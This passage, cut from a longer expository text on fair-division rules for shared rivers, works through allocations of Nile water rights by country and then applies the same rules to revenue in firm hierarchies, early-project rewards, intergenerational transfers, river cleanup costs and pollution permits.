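| South Sudan | 17.6 | 0.6 | 0 | 9.8 | 15.0 | 17.0 | 13.3 |
| Ethiopia | 52.6 | 9.0 | 0 | 13.2 | 26.3 | 39.5 | 17.5 |
| Sudan | 0.7 | 23.0 | 0 | 17.4 | 21.0 | 14.6 | 31.2 |
| Egypt | 0 | 66.4 | 103.9 | 52.2 | 21.0 | 4.9 | 31.2 |

Every rule in the table except the full-transfer rule gives Uganda, South Sudan and Ethiopia more than they use now and gives Egypt less. (Martínez and Moreno-Ternero name the no-transfer rule as the exception, which must be a slip.) Sudan's interests don't always match Egypt's, since the serial rule would give Sudan 8 km³ more than it uses now.

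These are rights that the countries could trade. With γ = 1/2, Egypt and Sudan would have to buy about 47 km³ a year from the other four to maintain their present use, though Egypt already regards most of that water as its own.

### The fractions behind present use

Martínez and Moreno-Ternero also let each country have its own fraction and find the ones that reproduce present use.

| Country | Water present | Keeps | Fraction | Inflow minus use |
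| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Tanzania | 16.8 | 4.4 | 0.26 | 12.4 |
| Uganda | 28.6 | 0.5 | 0.02 | 15.7 |
| South Sudan | 45.6 | 0.6 | 0.01 | 17.0 |
| Ethiopia | 52.6 | 9.0 | 0.17 | 43.6 |
| Sudan | 89.4 | 23.0 | 0.26 | −22.3 |
| Egypt | 66.4 | 66.4 | 1 | −66.4 |

Each fraction applies to all the water present in a country, not just to the country's own inflow, so the last column is a better guide to who gives up water. Tanzania and Sudan both have a fraction of 0.26, but Tanzania passes on most of its own water, while Sudan keeps 33 times as much as it contributes. Ethiopia's fraction is about nine times Uganda's, yet Ethiopia gives up almost three times as much water. It provides about half of the 88.7 km³ that Sudan and Egypt receive from the others.

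A single fraction for all countries is a better test than separate fractions, which can fit any division. With γ at about 0.17, Egypt would keep its present 66.4 km³ and Ethiopia would get 8.9, almost exactly what it uses now. Sudan would drop from 23.0 to 13.5, and Uganda and South Sudan would gain most of the difference. On these data, a uniform rule matches present use in Ethiopia and Egypt but not in the other countries.

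### Changing the withdrawals

The AQUASTAT withdrawals are national totals, so they include water that Tanzania and Ethiopia take from rivers outside the Nile basin. They also count some water in Egypt twice, because farmers there reuse drainage water. Martínez and Moreno-Ternero describe the present allocation as the result of the Nile agreements, but the scaled withdrawals are 66.4 km³ for Egypt and 23.0 km³ for Sudan, while their treaty shares are 55.5 km³ and 18.5 km³.

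The atlas reports irrigation withdrawals from the Nile alone. Scaling these withdrawals to 103.9 km³ as well, with the same inflows and method, gives very different fractions.

| Country | National withdrawals (km³) | Fraction | Nile irrigation (km³) | Fraction |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Tanzania | 5.18 | 0.26 | 0.06 | 0.005 |
| Uganda | 0.64 | 0.02 | 0.26 | 0.01 |
| South Sudan | 0.66 | 0.01 | 0.003 | 0.0001 |
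| Ethiopia | 10.55 | 0.17 | 1.5 | 0.04 |
| Sudan | 26.93 | 0.26 | 13.9 | 0.17 |
| Egypt | 77.7 | 1 | 66.1 | 1 |

Tanzania's fraction falls from 25% to 0.5%, and Ethiopia's from about 17% to 4%. Ethiopia and Egypt also no longer nearly match, as they did under a single fraction.

The atlas figures leave out towns and industry, which need about 12.9 km³ a year, and Egypt's figure still includes reused drainage water. But almost 97 percent of the urban and industrial demand is in Egypt, so even if Tanzania accounted for all the rest, its fraction would be only about 0.03.

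### Changing the inflows

The withdrawals affect only the fractions. The rules depend on the inflows, which are supposed to be indisputable. But the Baro's 13 km³, which Martínez and Moreno-Ternero credit to South Sudan, already flows past the gauge at Gambela, in Ethiopia. Suppose we credit this water to Ethiopia and let it flow on through South Sudan.

| Rule | South Sudan before | After | Ethiopia before | After |
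| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No-transfer | 17.6 | 4.6 | 52.6 | 65.6 |
| Geometric, γ = 1/2 | 15.0 | 11.7 | 26.3 | 32.8 |
| Serial | 13.3 | 12.2 | 17.5 | 20.8 |

South Sudan loses three quarters of its right under the no-transfer rule but only 8 percent under the serial rule, which shares each inflow more widely. The Atbara has a similar problem, since FAO puts its flow at 11.1 km³, most of it from Ethiopia, while the model includes only 0.7 km³, all credited to Sudan.

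Lake Victoria is harder to divide. A country's share of the lake's surface doesn't measure how much water it contributes. The Kagera river, which drains much of Rwanda and Burundi, brings 6.3 km³ a year into the lake, but neither country appears in the model. Kenya has 6 percent of the surface, and the model leaves out its 2 km³. Tanzania and Uganda also share the lake, so neither is really upstream of the other there.

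### Water that never arrives

The model allocates 103.9 km³ of water, but the river carries only about 84 at Dongola. Most of the gap comes from the White Nile, where inflows total 50.6 km³ but only 26.0 reach Khartoum. The rules therefore assign rights to water that evaporates in the swamps. Under the full-transfer rule, for example, Egypt would have a right to all 103.9 km³. Reservoirs across the basin lose another 17.6 km³ a year, including 12.4 at Aswan.

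Ansink and Weikard's rules for rivers with losses don't solve this, because they assume a single source at the top, while the Nile has several and loses much of its water in one place. It is also unclear who should bear the loss. In 1959, Egypt and Sudan planned to drain water from the swamps and split the extra water equally, but much of the swampland now belongs to South Sudan, which would want a say in any such plan.

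Sewilam argues that Ethiopia receives more than 1,000 km³ of rain a year, while Egypt depends on the river. An arbitrator who counted rain as part of each country's water would give Egypt more of the Nile than any rule based on inflows would. Ethiopia could reply that most of its rain is hard to use without dams. The Nile Basin Initiative's *Hydrology of the Nile* reports that about 70 percent of the Blue Nile's flow comes in four months.

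The model cannot account for such arguments because it leaves out needs and benefits. Martínez and Moreno-Ternero acknowledge that the real problem is much more complex and offer the exercise as an illustration. It is useful for showing how much the doctrines' allocations differ in cubic kilometres, but the numbers are not reliable enough for an arbitrator to use as proposed shares.

### A drought on the Blue Nile

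The fractions do give a prediction when the flow changes, and drought is Egypt's main worry about the dam. Suppose Ethiopia's inflow falls by a quarter, or 13.2 km³. Under a treaty that used the paper's fractions, Ethiopia would lose 2.3 km³, Sudan 2.8 and Egypt 8.1. If the countries took water in turn and each upstream country kept its present use, Egypt would lose all 13.2. The 1959 treaty has no formula for low years and leaves them to a joint Egyptian and Sudanese commission, whose decisions don't bind Ethiopia.

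All of these calculations treat each year separately. Ethiopia could cover such a shortfall from its 74 km³ reservoir, or worsen the shortfall by refilling the reservoir during the drought. A useful agreement would have to specify how much water Ethiopia releases at each reservoir level, and none of the rules for dividing a year's inflow can determine that.

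## Using the model where there is no river to share

The rules for dividing a river also work for some problems without water, as long as the problem has the same structure. Four conditions make up that structure:

- The agents stand in a line, and none of them can change places.
- Whatever an agent gives up can go only to agents further along the line.
- The resource divides into any amounts, not just whole items.
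- Agents contribute to the resource at different places along the line.

The assumption that the resource moves only one way needs the most careful check, because it limits which divisions are possible. If the resource can also move back up the line, any division of the total is feasible and an ordinary bankruptcy rule is enough. The order is then only a view about who should have priority, and that view needs justification. If the whole resource enters at the first agent, any division is also feasible, but the other agents cannot base a claim on having contributed to it.

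### Revenue in a hierarchy

The river model can also describe a firm. *Sharing the proceeds from a hierarchical venture* (Hougaard, Moreno-Ternero and colleagues, 2015) studies a line of people from the lowest rank to the boss, each of whom brings in revenue. Money passes only upwards, so the boss corresponds to the agent furthest downstream. The paper's main rules are the geometric rules for water rights, under which everyone below the boss keeps a fraction λ of their own revenue plus whatever has come up from below.

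Suppose the three people bring in 12, 6 and 12, from the bottom up.

| Rule | Lowest rank | Middle | Boss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No transfer | 12 | 6 | 12 |
| Geometric, λ = 1/2 | 6 | 6 | 18 |
| Serial | 4 | 7 | 19 |
| Full transfer | 0 | 0 | 30 |

The axioms carry over, but the reasons for them change. On a river, upstream invariance protects upstream agents from a drought further down. In a firm, the corresponding axiom means that the boss's own revenue doesn't affect anyone else's pay, on the grounds that the boss owns that revenue. Another axiom prevents a boss from changing the others' pay by splitting the top job in two. The serial rule violates this axiom because it divides by the number of people.

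Hougaard and colleagues also give a reason for choosing λ = 1/2, which the river literature lacks. Suppose the boss builds the hierarchy by recruitment, and λ is also the probability that a member finds a subordinate. Someone t levels below the boss then exists with probability λ^t, and (1 − λ)^t of their revenue reaches the boss. The product is largest at λ = 1/2. This matches a known scheme for rewarding searches, in which whoever finds an object gets half the prize, their recruiter a quarter, and so on. The result depends on the assumed probability, and if that were λ², the boss would do best with λ = 2/3.

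Arribillaga, Moreno-Ternero and Neme (2026), in *Sharing the proceeds from a hierarchical venture when agents have needs*, let each person keep enough to cover their needs and apply the geometric rule to the rest. Someone at the bottom of the hierarchy who brings in 10 and needs 9 would get 5 under the ordinary rule with λ = 1/2, but 9.5 under the adjusted one. The basic version assumes that everyone brings in enough to cover their own needs, which would not hold for Egypt because it adds no water to the Nile.

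### Projects that finish early

Estévez-Fernández and colleagues apply their sequential rules to the reward for finishing a project ahead of schedule. In their example, three chains of tasks run side by side. The planned times are 12 days for A followed by B, 10 for C, and 9 for D, E and F in turn. The manager pays 1,000 euros for each day the project finishes early. The chains actually take 5, 7 and 6 days, so the project ends after 7 days and earns 5,000 euros.

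Only A and B had to speed up to save the first two days, because their chain was the longest. Saving the third day also required C, and saving the last two required all six tasks. So all six tasks can share 2,000 euros, only A, B and C can share another 1,000, and only A and B can share the remaining 2,000. In river terms, D, E and F are at the top, C is in the middle, and A and B are at the bottom, where they can draw on every inflow.

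Each task's claim is 1,000 euros for every day it saved, so the claims are 3,000 for A, 4,000 for B, 3,000 for C and 1,000 each for D, E and F. The sequential proportional rule pays A and B half of their claims (1,500 and 2,000), C 30 percent (900), and the others 20 percent (200 each). If the reward were a single pot, each task would get 38 percent of its claim.

Unlike a country on a river, a contractor can influence its place in the order. If C's contractor had persuaded the planner to allow 13 days, C would have had the longest chain and could have claimed a larger sum from the whole reward.

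### Generations and economic sectors

The order of generations is also fixed. *Intergenerational geometric transfers of income* (2026) applies geometric transfers to this setting, and Ansink and Weikard liken the discounting of future benefits to the loss of water as it flows downstream. But savings can earn a return, so what a generation passes on may grow. There may also be no last generation to collect the remainder. With 100 units at the start and a fraction of 1/2, the geometric rule still gives 50, 25, 12.5 and so on, whereas each generation's share under the serial rule shrinks towards zero as the number of generations grows.

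While generations overlap, resources can also pass from younger people to older ones, as when today's workers pay the pensions of the retired. But people who aren't born yet can't sign a treaty or pay their ancestors to save more, so the solutions that rely on negotiated payments don't carry over.

In their study of Cyprus, Ansink and Marchiori reallocate water rights among economic sectors, treating each sector's initial rights as its inflow. They take the order of the sectors as given. But a government can move a right from any sector to any other, so the order is a policy choice, and it can have the opposite of its intended effect.

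Suppose farms hold rights to 70 units and claim 80, while households hold 30 and claim 40. If farms come first, the sequential proportional rule gives farms 62.2 units and households 37.8. If households come first, they get 24. Putting households first to give them priority would therefore cut their share, because under this rule the first agent shares its own rights with the others and gets nothing from theirs.

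### Who pays to clean the river

Rivers also carry waste, which reverses the problem because upstream agents now pass on a burden. In 2007, Ni and Wang proposed two ways to divide the cost of cleaning each stretch of a river. In *Collusion in the polluted river problem*, Álvarez-Mozos, van den Brink and Jané-Ballarín (2026) describe both and add a third.

- **Local responsibility:** each agent pays for its own stretch. This follows absolute territorial sovereignty.
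- **Upstream equal sharing:** the agent on a stretch and everyone above it split the cost equally. This follows unlimited territorial integrity.
- **Upstream recursive equal sharing:** on a river with one channel, the agent on the stretch pays half, the next agent up pays half of what is left, and so on. The agent at the source pays the remainder.

If the three stretches cost 12, 6 and 12 to clean, the methods give these bills:

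| Method | Agent 1 | Agent 2 | Agent 3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Local responsibility | 12 | 6 | 12 |
| Upstream equal sharing | 19 | 7 | 4 |
| Upstream recursive equal sharing | 18 | 6 | 6 |

These are the payments from the hierarchy in reverse order. The serial rule becomes upstream equal sharing, and the geometric rule with a fraction of 1/2 becomes the recursive method. But Martínez and Moreno-Ternero warn that the methods can't simply be turned back into rules for water. With inflows of 12, 6 and 12, upstream equal sharing would allocate 19 units to agent 1, but only 12 reach it.

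Álvarez-Mozos and colleagues designed the recursive method to remove a reward for merging. Suppose only the last stretch is dirty and costs 12 to clean. Under equal sharing, each of the three agents pays 4. If agents 1 and 2 merge, the pair and agent 3 each pay 6, so the pair saves 2 and agent 3 pays 2 more. Under the recursive method, the pair pays 6 whether it merges or not.

Both upstream methods charge agents for cleaning stretches that their waste may never have reached. Alcalde-Unzu, Gómez-Rúa and Molis (2015), in *Sharing the costs of cleaning a river*, point out that the clean-up costs give some evidence of how much waste moved downstream. If stretch 1 costs 100 to clean and stretch 2 only 10, little of the waste can have moved from the first to the second.

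When agents can choose how much to pollute, the outcome also depends on who holds the rights. Suppose agent 1 discharges 10 units of waste, each of which does 4 of damage to agent 2, and cutting x units costs agent 1 x²/2. Without an agreement, agent 1 cuts nothing. The total cost to both agents is lowest when agent 1 cuts 4 units, which costs 8 and prevents damage of 16. Steinmann and Winkler (2015), in *Sharing a River with Downstream Externalities*, prove that the downstream incremental solution is again the only one that respects every group's limits, even if only part of the waste reaches the agents downstream. In this example, agent 2 pays the polluter 8 and keeps the net gain of 8.

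Under unlimited territorial integrity, agent 2 could instead demand at least 24 for the damage that remains. In *Transboundary Externalities and Property Rights*, van der Laan and Moes (2012) blame such unsettled rights for the lack of cooperation. They cite Sigman's finding that pollution just upstream of international borders is more than 40 percent above the average at control stations.

### Permits to pollute

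A government may instead set a total amount of waste and divide it into permits. Permits don't flow, so any division is possible. In *How to Pollute a River If You Must*, Yang, Ansink and Gudmundsson (2023) still take the order into account, because waste that enters further upstream harms a longer stretch of the river. They divide a fraction λ of the permits in proportion to past discharges and give the rest to the last agent. In the version by Martínez and Moreno-Ternero, each agent passes part of its claim to the next agent downstream, as in the geometric rule.

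Both papers use the Tuojiang, a Chinese river with six cities. The cities had been discharging 81.24 million cubic metres a year, and the limit for 2020 was 64.3 million. In the table, λ and γ are both 1/2.

| City, from upstream | Past discharge | Proportional | Yang and colleagues | Geometric |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Deyang | 4.17 | 3.30 | 1.65 | 1.65 |
| Chengdu | 53.98 | 42.72 | 21.36 | 22.19 |
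| Ziyang | 2.13 | 1.69 | 0.84 | 11.94 |
| Neijiang | 3.30 | 2.61 | 1.31 | 7.27 |
| Zigong | 2.48 | 1.96 | 0.98 | 4.62 |
| Luzhou | 15.18 | 12.01 | 38.16 | 16.63 |

Both methods halve Chengdu's proportional share, but they give the freed permits to different cities. Under the geometric rule, Ziyang, just below Chengdu, gets permits for more than five times what it used to discharge. Every city stays within its past discharge only if γ is at least 0.989, which is practically the proportional rule. Yang and colleagues suggest that a city with too many permits could sell them, but Chengdu would be the obvious buyer, and the sale would move the pollution back upstream.

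### When pollution decays on the way

Ansink and Weikard reach the opposite recommendation, that upstream agents should get more permits relative to their claims. In their model, a fraction ρ of the waste disappears between each agent and the next, and the limit E applies to the waste that reaches a control point below the last agent. If each agent may use up the limit in proportion to its claim, its permit is

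x_i = (c_i / C) × E / (1 − ρ)^(n−i),

where C is the sum of the claims. With claims of 1 and 2 and a limit of 2.5, agent 2 always gets 1.67. Agent 1 gets 0.83 if nothing decays and 1.67 if half of its waste decays. That is more than it asked for, which happens whenever ρ exceeds 1/6.

The mathematics is the same as for a river that loses water, but the justification for favouring upstream agents is different. Serving an upstream agent on such a river takes less water from the source, whereas an upstream agent whose waste decays can discharge more because less of each unit reaches the control point.

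The two recommendations on permits differ because one is based on harm along the whole river and the other on harm at the bottom. Suppose half of the waste decays between agent 1 and agent 2, and each unit of waste causes harm of 1 on any stretch where it is present. A unit from agent 1 then causes harm of 1 on its own stretch and 0.5 on agent 2's, for a total of 1.5, while a unit from agent 2 causes harm of 1. If the whole river matters, permits should therefore still move downstream. Ansink and Weikard's rule suits a river where the concern is a single place at the bottom, such as a lake or a drinking-water intake.

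### When the order can be chosen or drawn by lot

Priority lists, queues and taking turns to pick items also put people in order, and whoever comes first has an advantage much like that of an upstream farm. But here somebody sets the order and can change it. Suppose two heirs take turns to pick from four items, which both value at 10, 8, 6 and 3. If they alternate, the first gets 16 and the second 11. If the second heir instead gets the second and third picks, the totals are 13 and 14. If a coin decides who starts, each gets 13.5 on average under either sequence.

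The coin gives the heirs equal chances, but one still ends up with more. When the resource is divisible, each agent can instead receive its average share over all possible orders. Averaging the two orders gives the farms 69.1 units and the households 30.9. Firms can also even out positions over time. Hougaard and colleagues mention law firms, where junior lawyers either become partners or leave, so those who stay pass revenue up early in their careers and receive it later.

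A lottery cannot change who is upstream on a river, so it cannot put Egypt above Ethiopia. Farmers on a canal can rotate whose turn it is to take water, but the farm at the top still controls the flow during everyone else's turn. Even an enforceable lottery for the first turn would not always treat equals equally. Suppose agent 1 is upstream of agent 2 and each claims 20 units. If all 20 units enter at agent 1, each expects 10 from the lottery. If 5 enter at agent 1 and 15 at agent 2, agent 1 gets 5 when it goes first and nothing when it goes second. Its average is 2.5, which is less than the 5 it would have if each agent kept its own inflow, and agent 2's average is 17.5.

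Averaging can still be useful on a river if it is done over something other than the physical order. The Shapley value averages over the orders in which agents could join an agreement. This doesn't make positions equal, because what each agent adds by joining still depends on its position on the river and how much water enters there.

Equal treatment therefore has to come from the rule or from payments. When all 20 units enter at agent 1, the serial rule or the sequential proportional rule requires it to pass on 10. When the inflows are 5 and 15, only a payment can make the outcomes equal. If a unit is worth 1 to each agent, agent 2 would have to pay 5 to leave both with 10. In each case the agent that gives something up could do better by refusing, since agent 1 could keep 20 and agent 2 could keep 15. People who draw lots for a place in a queue can agree before anyone knows who will benefit,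 but agents on a river already know who will.
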